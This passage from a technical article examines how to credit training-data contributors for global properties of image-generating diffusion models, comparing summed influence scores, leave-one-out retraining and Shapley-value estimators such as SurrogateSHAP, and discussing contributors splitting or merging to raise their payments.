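5. Retraining gives the same result every time, so there is a single effect to estimate.

### Large removals

Influence functions extrapolate from a very small change, which causes an error even in a model with one parameter that learns the average brightness of its $N$ training images. Let $\mu$ be that average, and delete $k$ images whose own average is $m$. The parameter moves by

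$$\frac{N\mu-km}{N-k}-\mu=\frac{k}{N-k}\,(\mu-m)$$

The influence function estimates the effect of deleting image $i$ as $(\mu-x_i)/N$. Over the group, these estimates add up to $\frac{k}{N}(\mu-m)$, so the true shift is $N/(N-k)$ times the sum. This factor is 1.01 when the group is one percent of the data, 1.33 when it is a quarter, and 2 when it is half.

This error doesn't change the ranking of equal-sized groups, because every group's estimate is off by the same factor. For the same reason, an LDS benchmark with half-size subsets can't detect it. But it can change the ranking of groups of different sizes. For example, in a set of 100 images with an average brightness of 0.5, one contributor supplied 50 images with an average of 0.6 and another supplied 20 with an average of 0.8. The summed estimates are −0.05 for the larger group and −0.06 for the smaller one, which ranks the smaller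 group first. Removing the larger group actually shifts the average more, by −0.10 compared with −0.075 for the smaller group.

If size were all that mattered, one could ignore the problem for most artists. Lu and colleagues used 5,000 post-impressionist paintings by 258 artists, about 19 each, which gives a factor of 1.004. In a model with many parameters, however, the factor depends on the direction in which the group pushes the model. A better estimate of the parameter change is

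$$\Delta\theta\approx\frac{1}{N}\Big(H-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in W}H_i\Big)^{-1}\sum_{i\in W}\nabla_\theta L(x_i;\hat\theta)$$

where $W$ is the deleted group, $H$ is the Hessian of the average training loss and $H_i$ is the Hessian of the loss on image $i$. Summed influence scores use $H$ alone, the curvature before the deletion. This formula uses the curvature that remains afterwards. It amounts to one step of Newton's method, and it is exact when the loss is quadratic. For the brightness model, all the Hessians equal 1 and the formula gives the factor $N/(N-k)$ again. It takes much more computation than adding up scores, because every group needs its own inverse.

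The two estimates can be far apart, as in the earlier two-parameter example, where only five of the 100 images determined the second parameter. Suppose four of those five are deleted, and their targets were on average 1 below the optimal value. The parameter then moves by 4, but the summed scores predict 0.8. The scores miss most of the change because the four images, though only 4 percent of the data, supplied 80 percent of the curvature in that parameter's direction, which falls from 0.05 to 0.01 without them. Summed scores could similarly underestimate the effect of removing an artist's 19 paintings from a set of 5,000 if the artist's style is very distinctive.

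Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, derived a correction that avoids a new inverse for each group. With $p$ for the deleted fraction of the data and $H_W$ for the average Hessian of the deleted images, their estimate is

$$\Delta\theta\approx\frac{1}{(1-p)^2}\Big[(1-2p)\,I+p\,H^{-1}H_W\Big]\;\frac{1}{N}H^{-1}\sum_{i\in W}\nabla_\theta L(x_i;\hat\theta)$$

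The part after the bracket is the summed first-order estimate. If the deleted images have the same curvature as the full training set, the rest reduces to $1/(1-p)$, which is exact for the brightness model. For the four images in the two-parameter example, the correction raises the prediction from 0.8 to 1.5, still far from 4. The correction adds only the next term of a series, but the later terms are large when a group supplies most of the curvature in some direction.

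### Images that stand in for one another

Even exact leave-one-out effects can add up to the wrong total for a group. If a training set contains two near-identical photographs of a lighthouse, deleting either one barely changes the generated image because the other remains. The two effects therefore sum to nearly zero, but deleting both photographs removes the lighthouse from the image.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, worked out the size of this error for linear regression. When the training set contains $c$ copies of an example,

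$$\frac{\text{effect of deleting all } c \text{ copies}}{\text{effect of deleting one copy}}=\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

Here $h$ is the leverage of one copy, like $h_i$ in the Diffusion Attribution Score. When $h$ is near zero, the ratio is close to $c$ and the sum is nearly right. With two copies, a leverage of 0.4 gives a ratio of 6, and a leverage of 0.49 gives a ratio of 51. The Diffusion Attribution Score corrects each image for its own leverage, which makes the individual effects more accurate but does not change this ratio.

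Interactions can also make a group's effect smaller than the sum of its individual effects. In what Hu and colleagues call cancellation, deleting either of two examples raises a prediction, but deleting both raises it less than deleting only one of them. A ranking by exact individual effects would put both examples at the top, even though their effects largely cancel when they are deleted together.

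One remedy is to delete the top-ranked example, retrain, score the remaining examples again and repeat. In linear regression, logistic regression and a small neural network, this procedure found groups with more influence than those found by a single round of scoring. It handles some cases of cancellation but not the lighthouse example, because neither photograph would rank high enough for the procedure to delete it first. It would also be very slow for a diffusion model, because selecting 1,000 images, as many as Zheng and colleagues deleted for each query, would take about 1,000 training runs.

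Summing per-image scores can be justified on the grounds that most images hardly interact. In linear regression, exact individual effects add up when the examples constrain the model in unrelated directions. It is reasonable to assume this of a few images picked at random from the web, but not of one artist's paintings of the same harbour.

The lighthouse example may be typical of large datasets. Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, trained several diffusion models on different parts of a dataset and averaged their noise predictions. Each data source was used to train a different combination of models, so dropping those models removed the source completely. In one experiment, they divided about 60,000 black-and-white handwritten digits among 190 sources and used 20 models. Of 3,731 generated digits, 14 were identical in every pixel no matter which single source they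 removed.

For each of those 14 digits, all 190 leave-one-out effects are zero, so their sum is zero, even though removing all 190 sources would leave no model to generate the digit.

Exact matches are unlikely when pixels can take many values, so for other images Dai and Gifford measured the largest change that removing any single source could cause. Across 23 ensembles trained on digits, clothing, photographs, faces and artworks, this change shrank as the training set grew. If the trend continued to 100 million images, the change would be too small to see, but that is a long extrapolation from their largest training set of 162,770 images. Some generated digits had a nearly identical picture in the training set, and removing that picture made no visible difference.

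The design probably helps keep the digits stable, because removing one source leaves most of the 20 models untouched, whereas retraining an ordinary model changes all of its parameters. Dai and Gifford also removed only one source at a time. It is unknown how many sources would have to be removed before one of the 14 digits changed, which is what a group of artists would want to know.

### Loss is not beauty

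Even accurate per-image scores can miss a group's effect when summed if they measure the wrong quantity. Most gradient methods for diffusion models estimate effects on the diffusion loss or another function of the predicted noise. Suppose an artist supplied twenty murky paintings of a harbour. Without them, the model would denoise its generated harbours worse, so a loss-based score counts the paintings as helpful. But the harbours might also look brighter and more pleasing without them, in which case the paintings lower the average aesthetic score.

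In principle this is easy to fix, because the influence function formula accepts any smooth output. In *Generalized Group Data Attribution*, Ley, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) propose using a "property function", which can be any number computed from the model's parameters, such as the model's accuracy or fairness. But for an image generator, using an aesthetic predictor's output as the property would mean computing its gradient through every denoising step, for a large sample of pictures. Some properties, such as the number of outputs that show women, change in jumps and have no useful gradient.

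The fix also fails when the trained model is already at the best value of the property. Hu and colleagues give the example of the total training loss, whose gradient is zero at the optimum. Every training image then gets a score of zero, although deleting a large group could raise the loss a lot.

There is still a decent case for using the loss, because D-TRAK shows that a mismatch between the score and the property doesn't necessarily make the score a bad predictor. Experiments are needed to tell whether loss-based scores can stand in for beauty, and the answer may differ from one property to another.

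### Averaging over outputs

Methods designed for a single query image need an extra step to handle a global property. They usually score the training images for each of many generated images, then average the scores. This makes sense for the average aesthetic score, which is itself an average over images, but less sense for diversity, which depends on how the images differ from one another.

Entropy is a common measure of diversity. If we sort a model's outputs into clusters and let $p_c$ be the share in cluster $c$, the entropy is $-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$. It is zero when all the outputs are in one cluster and grows as they spread out.

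Take a training set of 96 landscapes and 4 portraits, and a model that generates the two kinds in the same proportions. Contributors A and B each supplied two of the portraits, and contributor C supplied two of the landscapes. Let every generated picture split one unit of credit equally among the training images of its kind. On average, a landscape then earns $0.96/96=0.01$ and a portrait earns $0.04/4=0.01$, so all three contributors receive 0.02. Their effects on entropy are very different:

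| Deleted | Portraits and landscapes left | Entropy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 and 96 | 0.168 | |
| A | 2 and 96 | 0.100 | −0.068 |
| B | 2 and 96 | 0.100 | −0.068 |
| A and B | 0 and 96 | 0 | −0.168 |
| C | 4 and 94 | 0.171 | +0.003 |

A and B each have effects more than twenty times as large as C's, and C's effect has the opposite sign. Averaging hides this because only 4 percent of the outputs are portraits.

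Using the gradient of the entropy itself would give the rare portraits the extra weight they need. The first-order estimate for A or B alone is then −0.061, which is close to the true effect. But the estimate for both is −0.122, and even the exact individual effects add up to only −0.137, compared with a true change of −0.168. A and B fill the same rare cluster, so when only one is deleted, the other partly replaces it. If diversity were measured more crudely, as the number of clusters the model covers, deleting either one alone would have no effect, but deleting both would remove a cluster.

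Ley and colleagues raise the same objection for classifiers. Several measures of a model's overall behaviour, including fairness, are not sums of contributions from individual test examples, so no average over those examples can recover them.

### Random seeds

Deleting a group has no single effect because the training seed changes the model. Ley and colleagues define the effect as an average over many training runs. This definition specifies what a score should estimate, but someone still has to measure the average.

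Lu and colleagues trained models with different random seeds on the same 100 subsets of contributors and compared the models' global properties. Runs typically differed by 5 percent of the property's range for a model of small photographs, 8 percent for Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on the post-impressionist paintings, and 12 percent for FLUX, another large generator, fine-tuned on product photographs.

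These figures are large compared with the effect of a single artist. If the 258 artists contributed equally, each would account for 0.4 percent of the range. Reducing the seed noise to that level would take more than 400 training runs with the artist and as many without. Artists don't contribute equally, so the number of runs needed would vary, but a single leave-one-out run per artist is not enough.

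Gradient scores need only one trained model, but they can still reflect the peculiarities of its seed. Similar paintings have similar gradients, so the errors in the scores of an artist's 19 paintings probably have the same sign and add up when the scores are summed, whereas independent errors would partly cancel.

### Sums checked against retraining

Logistic regression makes a cleaner test, because its loss has a single minimum and every training run reaches it. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, used it to compare summed influence with the actual effects of deleting groups. They built 1,700 groups in each of five datasets, which included spam emails, hospital records and photographs of dogs and fish. Each group contained between 0.25 and 25 percent of the training data. To make the sums fail, they mostly grouped similar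 examples, such as those with the same label, similar gradients or a large influence on the same test example.

The sums did much better than they had expected. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99 in every comparison, even though the predictions were often far from the right size. They were usually too small, which fits the brightness example. (The exception was groups that the sums predicted would lower the loss on a test example.)

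Part of this correlation may come from the hundredfold range in group size, since both the sum and the true effect tend to grow with the group. In a second experiment, closer to the situation of artists, Koh and colleagues grouped the sentences in a language dataset by the crowdworker who wrote them and found correlations of 0.77 to 0.86. The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict that worker's influence, so paying by volume would not have matched pay to influence.

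Koh and colleagues could not explain why the correlations were so high. They proved that high correlations are not guaranteed in general, and constructed data for which the summed influence and the Newton estimate have opposite signs. They also built groups, each made of copies of a single example, and the sums ranked these groups badly. This happened because the Newton estimate scales up a group's sum by a factor that is large when few similar examples remain, and this factor can differ widely between groups.

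The results are worse for neural networks. For logistic regression on handwritten digits, Basu and colleagues found that their second-order term almost always improved the correlation with the effects of retraining by more than 40 percent when they removed over 36 percent of the data. For groups drawn from a single class, the improvement was at least 15 percent at every group size. But for a network with two hidden layers, neither the plain sums nor the corrected ones correlated significantly with the effects of retraining.

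Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, correct a different part of the estimate. The formulas above improve the predicted change in the parameters. Theirs keeps the first-order change but allows for a curved output $f$, such as the loss on a test example:

$$\frac{1}{N}\nabla f^\top u_W+\frac{1}{2N^2}\,u_W^\top H_f\,u_W,\qquad u_W=\sum_{i\in W}H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(x_i;\hat\theta)$$

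The first term is the summed influence. The second contains the Hessian of the output, $H_f$, and expands into one term for every pair of deleted examples. If the output curves upward, pairs that would move the model in the same direction raise the predicted loss, and pairs that would move it in opposite directions lower it. The size of the group then matters more than in a plain sum, because moving twice as far from the minimum of a quadratic loss raises the loss four times as much.

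Heo and colleagues tested the formula on groups of very similar examples, across six combinations of dataset and model. For logistic regression on handwritten digits, plain sums had a strong rank correlation with the effects of retraining. On the harder tasks, the correlation fell to almost zero. Adding the pairwise term raised the correlation in all six cases, by up to 0.67. Summed TRAK scores did no better than summed influence, and adding the second-order term of Basu and colleagues made no difference or made the results worse.

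None of the six models was an image generator, but the pairwise term might correct some of the wrong signs that Mlodozeniec and colleagues found in predictions for diffusion models. Deleting half of those models' training data almost always raised the loss, and the pairwise term is never negative when the output curves upward in every direction. The term would be fairly easy to try, because it uses the same inverse Hessian as the ordinary scores.

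Scoring each group directly also misses the interactions between images. Ley and colleagues take one gradient of the group's total loss instead of a separate gradient for every example. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so for influence functions the result equals the sum of the individual scores. For TRAK the scores do change, because they also build the kernel from group gradients, but the interactions are still missing. The method's advantage is speed, with groups of 1,024 cutting the running time of one gradient method on CIFAR-10 from 492 seconds to 35.

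The choice of groups also matters. When Ley and colleagues clustered training examples by their gradients, scoring groups of up to 64 identified influential data about as well as scoring examples individually. Random groups did worse. The highest-ranked random groups of 64 had roughly equal numbers of examples with positive and negative scores, which partly cancelled. An artist's collected works fall somewhere between clustered and random groups, since they share a style but may include both helpful and harmful paintings.

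### Random subsets and coherent groups

The change in the Hessian helps to explain why summed scores can predict the effects of removing random subsets but fail for coherent groups. A random half of a large training set contains about half of the images that support each widely shared direction in parameter space, so deleting it removes about half of the curvature in those directions. The true change in the parameters is then close to twice the summed estimate for every such subset, so the sums still rank the subsets correctly. Deleting a coherent group can remove most of the curvature in a few directions and hardly any elsewhere. How much the sum underestimates the group's effect depends on how much the remaining images support those directions. Two artists with equal summed scores can therefore have very different effects if one has many imitators in the training set and the other has none.

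Random subsets also hide interactions between images. If the training set has twenty photographs of the lighthouse, all twenty will be missing from a random half only about once in a million draws. A method can therefore get a high LDS without predicting what happens when every picture of the lighthouse is removed. Hu and colleagues ask whether a higher LDS reflects better attribution or only a closer fit to the additive assumption.

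Drawing random halves of the contributors instead of the images makes the test more demanding. Each artist's work is then either all present or all absent, so the results include the effect of losing an entire collection. Interactions between artists also show up, but not very often, since five artists who share a style would all be missing from about one subset in 32.

### What the contributor experiments point to

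Lu and colleagues ran this version of the LDS and included leave-one-out for contributors, which helps separate the possible errors. For each contributor, leave-one-out deletes the whole collection, retrains the model and measures the global property directly. It therefore captures interactions among the contributor's own images and doesn't need a small-change estimate, a substitute for the property or an average of per-image scores. Its remaining errors come from seed noise and interactions between contributors.

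One experiment used 20 contributors who had each labelled one class of small photographs. It measured their effect on the Inception Score, which rates how recognisable and varied the generated images are. Leave-one-out reached an LDS of 48 percent, compared with 24 percent for summed TRAK scores. At least some of that gap presumably comes from errors that leave-one-out avoids. Group size alone should matter little, because each contributor supplied only about a twentieth of the data. But a class may supply most of the curvature in its own directions, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of that problem from the effect of the mismatch between the diffusion loss and the Inception Score.

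The experiment with the 258 artists used the average aesthetic score as the property. Summed TRAK scores had an LDS of −5 percent, and leave-one-out had an LDS of about zero. Averaging over outputs can't be the main problem here, because the property is itself an average. Replacing the loss with the aesthetic score wouldn't be enough either, since leave-one-out already measures the aesthetic score and still fails. The remaining explanations are interactions between artists and seed noise, which is a likely cause because it is about twenty times as large as an average artist's share of the range.

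Summing scores does not by itself make the prediction fail. Scores based on Shapley values, which average an artist's effect over many subsets of the other artists, reached 39 percent in the same test, although the LDS also sums these scores. Leave-one-out measures each artist's effect only when all the other artists are present and can most easily make up for the missing one.

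## Estimating a group's contribution with Shapley values

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a coalition, measures each contributor's effect alongside every possible set of the others. Write $v(S)$ for the global property of a model trained only on data from the contributors in $S$. With $n$ contributors, the Shapley value of contributor $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{S}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

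where $S$ runs over all subsets of the other contributors. The square bracket is the change when $i$ joins $S$. The formula averages this change over all subsets of the same size, then averages over the $n$ possible sizes. As Covert and Lee (2020) explain in *Improving KernelSHAP*, this equals a contributor's average effect on joining when the contributors arrive one at a time in every possible order.

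### Three contributors

Suppose that A and B each supplied photographs of the same lighthouse, and C supplied photographs of a bridge. A model earns 6 points if it can draw the lighthouse and 4 points if it can draw the bridge. A's effect depends on who is already there:

| Already present | Weight | Change when A joins |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/3 | 6 |
| B | 1/6 | 0 |
| C | 1/6 | 6 |
| B and C | 1/3 | 0 |

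A's Shapley value is therefore 2 + 1 = 3. B also gets 3, and C gets 4. Leave-one-out uses only the last row, so it gives 0 to A and B and 4 to C, and none of them gets credit for the lighthouse.

The three Shapley values add up to 10, the difference between the full model's score and the score with no data. The Shapley value is the only rule that always divides this difference in full, treats interchangeable contributors equally, gives nothing to a contributor who never changes the score, and, when a score is the sum of two others, gives each contributor the sum of their values for those two. In *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models*, Lin and colleagues argue that the fixed total is useful for paying contributors because it ties their rewards to the model's performance. The fixed total can be awkward when artists' paintings are used to fine-tune an existing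 generator. The natural starting point is then that generator's own score, so if the paintings don't raise its aesthetic score, the artists have nothing to share.

Small subsets also make an artist's effect easier to detect. Suppose each artist accounts for an equal share of a model's outputs, and one artist's share scores a point higher than the rest. Adding that artist to a subset with one other artist raises the average score by half a point. Leave-one-out measures only the effect of adding the artist to all 257 others, which raises the average by 1/258 of a point, a difference that seed noise would hide.

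### Estimation from a sample of subsets

Computing the exact Shapley values would require training a model on every subset of contributors. Lin and colleagues needed 98 minutes to train and test one small model, so a single graphics processor would take 196 years to cover the roughly one million subsets of 20 contributors. The 258 post-impressionist artists have about $10^{77}$ subsets.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017 to explain individual predictions, estimates the values by regression. It looks for one number $\beta_i$ per contributor such that adding up the numbers for the members of a subset comes close to $v(S)$:

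$$\min_{\beta}\ \sum_{S}\mu(S)\Big(v(\emptyset)+\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i-v(S)\Big)^2,\qquad \mu(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

When the fit uses these weights and includes every subset, the best-fitting numbers are exactly the Shapley values. The empty and full subsets have infinite weight, so *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats them as hard constraints that force the fit to match the model trained on no data and the model trained on all the data.

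With three contributors, the six remaining subsets have equal weight, and the best fit is again 3, 3 and 4. The fit is imperfect because adding fixed individual values cannot account for A and B being able to replace each other. For example, it predicts 3 points for a model trained on A's photographs alone, when the true score is 6.

The program draws a few hundred subsets at random, with probabilities proportional to $\mu$, and fits the regression to them. The draws favour very small and very large subsets. With 258 artists, about 8 percent of draws contain a single artist and another 8 percent leave out just one, while only 0.13 percent contain half. Covert and Lee recommend drawing each subset together with its complement, so that every contributor is present in exactly one of the two. This made the estimates converge faster in their experiments.

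### Sparsified fine-tuning

A few hundred training runs are still too many for a large generator, so Lin and colleagues approximate each run with sparsified fine-tuning. They first prune the trained model by deleting the parameters with the smallest absolute values, then fine-tune it on the full dataset to restore its quality. For each subset, they briefly fine-tune the pruned model on that subset's data, generate images and measure the property.

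The experiments attributed the Inception Score to 20 labellers, the diversity of generated faces to 50 celebrities whose faces formed the training set, and the 90th percentile of the aesthetic scores of 50 generated paintings to the 258 artists. The LDS values are percentages for random halves of the contributors.

| | Labellers | Celebrities | Artists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters before and after pruning (millions) | 35.7 / 19.8 | 274 / 70.9 | 5.1 / 2.6 |
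| Fine-tuning steps per subset | 1,000 | 500 | 200 |
| Minutes per subset: retraining | 98.2 | 239.9 | 197.0 |
| Minutes per subset: unpruned fine-tuning | 25.0 | 44.5 | 10.8 |
| Minutes per subset: sparsified fine-tuning | 18.4 | 22.9 | 10.6 |
| LDS: retraining | 70.58 | 28.58 | 52.30 |
| LDS: unpruned fine-tuning | 39.60 | 13.77 | see below |
| LDS: sparsified fine-tuning | 61.48 | 26.34 | 61.44 |

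The times include generating the images. For the labellers, image generation takes about a fifth of the total time with retraining but about three quarters with either kind of fine-tuning, which limits how much more time faster training could save.

It is unclear which method produced the artists' score of 61.44. The main results list it under sparsified fine-tuning, but two appendix tables list it under unpruned fine-tuning and give 51.61 for the pruned version. Both scores are more than twice the 24.85 from averaging the aesthetic scores of each artist's own paintings, so the case for Shapley values doesn't depend on which is right. But if the appendix is correct, the case for pruning is weaker, because pruning lowered the score for artists and saved about ten seconds per subset.

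Pruning clearly helped with the labellers. One possible reason is that fine-tuning starts from a model trained on everyone's data and has to remove the absent contributors' influence, which may happen sooner in a smaller network. Lin and colleagues compared the generated images with those from retrained models using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far apart two collections of images are. Consistent with this explanation, the distance was 25.5 with pruning and 43.1 without.

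The low score for celebrities has another cause, since full retraining scored barely higher. Five hundred subsets may be too few to estimate effects on diversity, or the celebrities may interact in ways that adding up their individual contributions can't capture.

Lin and colleagues also prove that, as the number of fine-tuning steps grows, the error shrinks to the gap between the best pruned model and the best full model. The proof assumes a convex loss and unlimited steps, so it offers little assurance about 200 steps of fine-tuning a neural network.

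The number of subsets matters as much as the shortcut. Sparsified fine-tuning had an LDS of −5 percent for the labellers with 100 subsets and needed 400 to pass 60 percent. Full retraining reached 49 percent with the first 100.

### SurrogateSHAP

Lu and colleagues avoid training on subsets altogether. Their method, SurrogateSHAP, applies to generators whose prompts identify the contributor, such as "a Post-Impressionist painting by" followed by the artist's name. It works as follows:

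1. Draw a subset of contributors, using the same probabilities as KernelSHAP.
2. Generate images with the full model, using only the prompts that belong to those contributors, in proportion to how often each prompt occurs in their data.
3. Measure the property on this mixture of images, and treat the result as if it came from a model trained on the subset.
4. After several hundred subsets, fit a tree model that predicts the property from the list of contributors present, and compute the tree model's Shapley values.

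In symbols, step 3 replaces $v(S)$ with

$$\hat v(S)=F\Big(\sum_{y\in Y_S}\pi_S(y)\;p_\theta(x\mid y)\Big)$$

where $F$ measures the property, $Y_S$ is the set of prompts belonging to the subset, $\pi_S(y)$ is the share of prompt $y$ in the subset's data, and $p_\theta(x\mid y)$ is the distribution of images that the full model generates for that prompt.

The substitution relies on the stability assumption that, for every subset and every prompt, the full model and a model trained on the subset generate similar images from the same starting noise. Similar means that the root-mean-square distance between the images' features relevant to the property is at most $\varepsilon$. If the property changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between the two feature distributions, the error in $\hat v(S)$ is at most $L\varepsilon$.

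This assumption leaves out much of how one artist's work affects the images generated for other artists' prompts. If the model learned from one artist's harbour scenes to paint water well for every artist's prompt, removing that artist from the training data would make the other artists' pictures worse. SurrogateSHAP misses this because it keeps using the full model, which has already learned from the harbour scenes. When SurrogateSHAP attributes the average aesthetic score, an artist's credit therefore depends on how the pictures generated under that artist's name compare with the rest.

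Lu and colleagues checked the substitution by training models on 100 subsets and comparing their properties with $\hat v(S)$. The table gives the rank correlation between the two, followed by the LDS in percent. The brands are the 100 clothing and accessory brands in the FLUX experiment, where the property is the average LPIPS distance between generated and training images.

| Contributors and property | Correlation with trained models | LDS, sparsified fine-tuning | LDS, SurrogateSHAP |
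|---|---|---|---|
| Labellers, Inception Score | 0.94 | 40.0 | 79.7 |
| Labellers, FID | 0.98 | −14.1 | 51.2 |
| Artists, average aesthetic score | 0.59 | 18.85 | 39.0 |
| Brands, diversity | 0.50 | 20.3 | 32.4 |
| Brands, LPIPS | 0.44 | 18.6 | 42.6 |

The assumption holds well for the labellers, each of whom handled one class of object, and much less well for artists and brands. SurrogateSHAP still had the higher LDS in every row. An LDS of 79.7 means correctly picking the better of two random subsets about 80 times in 100, and 39.0 means about 63 times. (The study's text gives 44.14 for the artists instead of 39.0.)

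Sparsified fine-tuning did much worse here than in the earlier study, and leave-one-out beat it on both of the labellers' properties. Heavier pruning may be one reason, since Lu and colleagues removed 71 percent of their smaller network's parameters and Lin and colleagues removed 45 percent of theirs. The two scores for artists, 61.44 and 18.85, are not comparable because the studies used different prompts, kinds of fine-tuning and summaries of the aesthetic scores.

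Leave-one-out predicted FID better than SurrogateSHAP when the test used subsets with three quarters of the labellers, with an LDS of 34 percent against 24 percent.

The time saved depends on the model. Processing one subset of labellers took 234 minutes with retraining, 27 with sparsified fine-tuning and 11 with SurrogateSHAP. The times were 129, 14 and 11 minutes for artists, and 105, 54 and 35 minutes for brands. Running all 700 subsets of artists one after another would take about five days with SurrogateSHAP, seven with sparsified fine-tuning and 63 with retraining. SurrogateSHAP could probably be much faster, because every subset uses the same model and prompts. A developer could generate one pool of images per prompt and reuse it for every subset.

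The tree model accounts for part of the improvement in LDS. It adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones, so it can learn that two contributors are substitutes for each other. An additive regression can't represent such interactions, and they act as noise in its estimates. In an artificial test with ten contributors, strong interactions and 512 subsets, the error was 0.085 for KernelSHAP and 0.010 for the tree model. When the contributors didn't interact, KernelSHAP was practically exact and the tree model did worse. Using more subsets reduces the error from fitting the trees, but not the error from using the full model in place of retrained ones.

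Lu and colleagues acknowledge that SurrogateSHAP works best when each prompt belongs to one contributor. Lin and colleagues gave all 258 artists the same prompt, "a Post-Impressionist painting", so on their model SurrogateSHAP would generate the same mixture of images for every subset of artists and could not separate the artists' contributions. Captions of pictures collected from the web often don't name the artist. Sparsified fine-tuning requires only a record of who supplied each image.

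### Tracing a spurious correlation to a hospital

Lu and colleagues also used Shapley values to look for the source of a fault. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 9,922 magnified photographs of skin lesions from ten hospitals, with the hospital's name in each prompt. They then ran two classifiers on the generated images, one for the patient's sex and one for melanoma. The property was the rank correlation between the two predictions. They considered a correlation near zero ideal, but measured 0.21.

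SurrogateSHAP, using 100 subsets of hospitals, gave Hospital 7 the largest share of this correlation. Many of that hospital's photographs showed hair, which is more common in pictures of male patients and can look like the dark pigment of a melanoma. Retraining the model without Hospital 7 reduced the correlation to 0.0005. Retraining it without Hospital 10, whose own records had the strongest correlation between sex and melanoma, left a correlation of 0.11.

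The study reports a p-value of 0.00039 for the near-zero correlation of 0.0005, which is inconsistent. A p-value is the probability of seeing a correlation at least this strong by chance if there were no true correlation. A correlation of 0.0005 would reach that p-value only with about 50 million images. The other two p-values in the experiment imply between 500 and 900 images, so the p-value should be about 0.99.

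The p-value is most likely a misprint. If the correlation is wrong instead, a p-value of 0.00039 with that many images implies a correlation of roughly 0.12 to 0.15. Excluding Hospital 7 would then have worked no better than excluding Hospital 10, and the main result would not hold.

The experiment doesn't establish Lu and colleagues' conclusion that interactions between hospitals produced the correlation and that only SurrogateSHAP captured them. Hair in the photographs could explain the result without any interaction, since the correlation between recorded sex and recorded diagnosis doesn't reflect hair. The confirming step was itself a leave-one-out test, and with only ten hospitals, running that test on each might have identified the same hospital. The sex classifier was also fairly weak, so some of the correlation may come from the classifier treating hair as a sign of a male patient.

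### What the LDS rewards

The LDS gives Shapley estimates an advantage over gradient and similarity scores. The Shapley regression fits sums of estimated contributions to the results for sampled subsets, and the LDS tests the same kind of sums on other subsets. TRAK and CLIP similarity don't use subset results.

The comparison is still a fair test of prediction because the test subsets are new, but it is weaker evidence that Shapley values are the right way to divide credit. If all subsets count equally, the sums that fit best come from Banzhaf values, which give every subset the same weight. Most subsets contain about half of the contributors, so exact Banzhaf values should do at least about as well as exact Shapley values in a test on random halves. Yet Lin and colleagues, using full retraining for the labellers, measured 37 percent for Banzhaf values and 71 percent for Shapley values,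 so estimation error probably explains much of the difference.

Removal tests don't assume that contributions are additive, and their results are mixed. Lin and colleagues found that deleting the 40 percent of artists with the highest Shapley values lowered the aesthetic property by 1.9 percent, compared with 1.3 percent when artists were chosen by the average aesthetic score of their own paintings. This gap between the two methods is much smaller than the gap in LDS. Lu and colleagues found a larger difference when they deleted the top 20 percent. Choosing by SurrogateSHAP lowered the property by 7.7 percent, while choosing by average aesthetic score lowered it by 2.4 percent.

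A Shapley value also depends on the model property chosen. An artist may raise a model's diversity but lower its average aesthetic score, in which case a contract based on diversity would pay the artist and one based on aesthetic score would charge them. Lu and colleagues warn that a developer who keeps only the contributors with good scores for image quality might systematically remove minority groups or marginal artistic styles.

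### Splitting, merging and copying

Contributors can sometimes raise their payments without supplying anything new. In the lighthouse example, A could register half of the photographs under a second name. If either half is enough to teach the model the lighthouse, three interchangeable suppliers get 2 points each. A collects 4 points instead of 3, and B's payment falls from 3 to 2.

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, call this a shell company attack. Write $d(s)$ for the expected gain from adding one more example to a training set of $s$ examples. They prove that splitting a group raises its expected total whenever, for every $s$,

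$$d(s)+d(s+2)>2\,d(s+1)$$

This holds, for instance, when each extra example helps less than the one before and these drops in benefit gradually shrink, as is common in machine learning.

The attack also worked on a Stable Diffusion model fine-tuned on 30 logos from each of four brands. Splitting the Google and Sprite logos each into groups of 20 and 10 substantially raised both brands' total shares at the expense of the others. For images generated with the prompt "A logo by Vodafone", Google and Sprite received more credit than Vodafone.

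Merging can increase contributors' combined share when the condition fails. Suppose a model learns a style worth 6 points only after training on work by any two of three artists. Each artist then has a Shapley value of 2 points. If two of them register as one contributor, their joint collection is enough to teach the style and the third artist adds nothing, so the pair gets all 6 points instead of 4.

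As a remedy, Lee and colleagues propose computing a Shapley value for every image and paying each contributor the sum for their images. The total for a set of images then doesn't change when contributors split or merge. They prove that no other rule satisfies both this condition and group versions of the four usual Shapley conditions. If A supplied two lighthouse photographs and B supplied one, and any one of the three is enough, each photograph earns 2 points whether A registers theirs under one name or two.

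Valuing individual paintings takes far more computation than valuing whole groups. The fast algorithm needs at least two trained models for almost every possible subset size, or about 10,000 models for 5,000 paintings. Training them at the speed of sparsified fine-tuning would take ten weeks on one graphics processor. SurrogateSHAP can't easily replace the training, because an artist's prompt doesn't show which of the artist's paintings are in a subset.

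Paying by image also rewards copying. If A uploads seven more copies of a lighthouse photograph, A owns nine of the ten lighthouse pictures and gets 5.4 of the 6 points, leaving B with 0.6. Lee and colleagues suggest removing duplicates before computing the values, but describe a general defence against both copying and splitting as an open problem.
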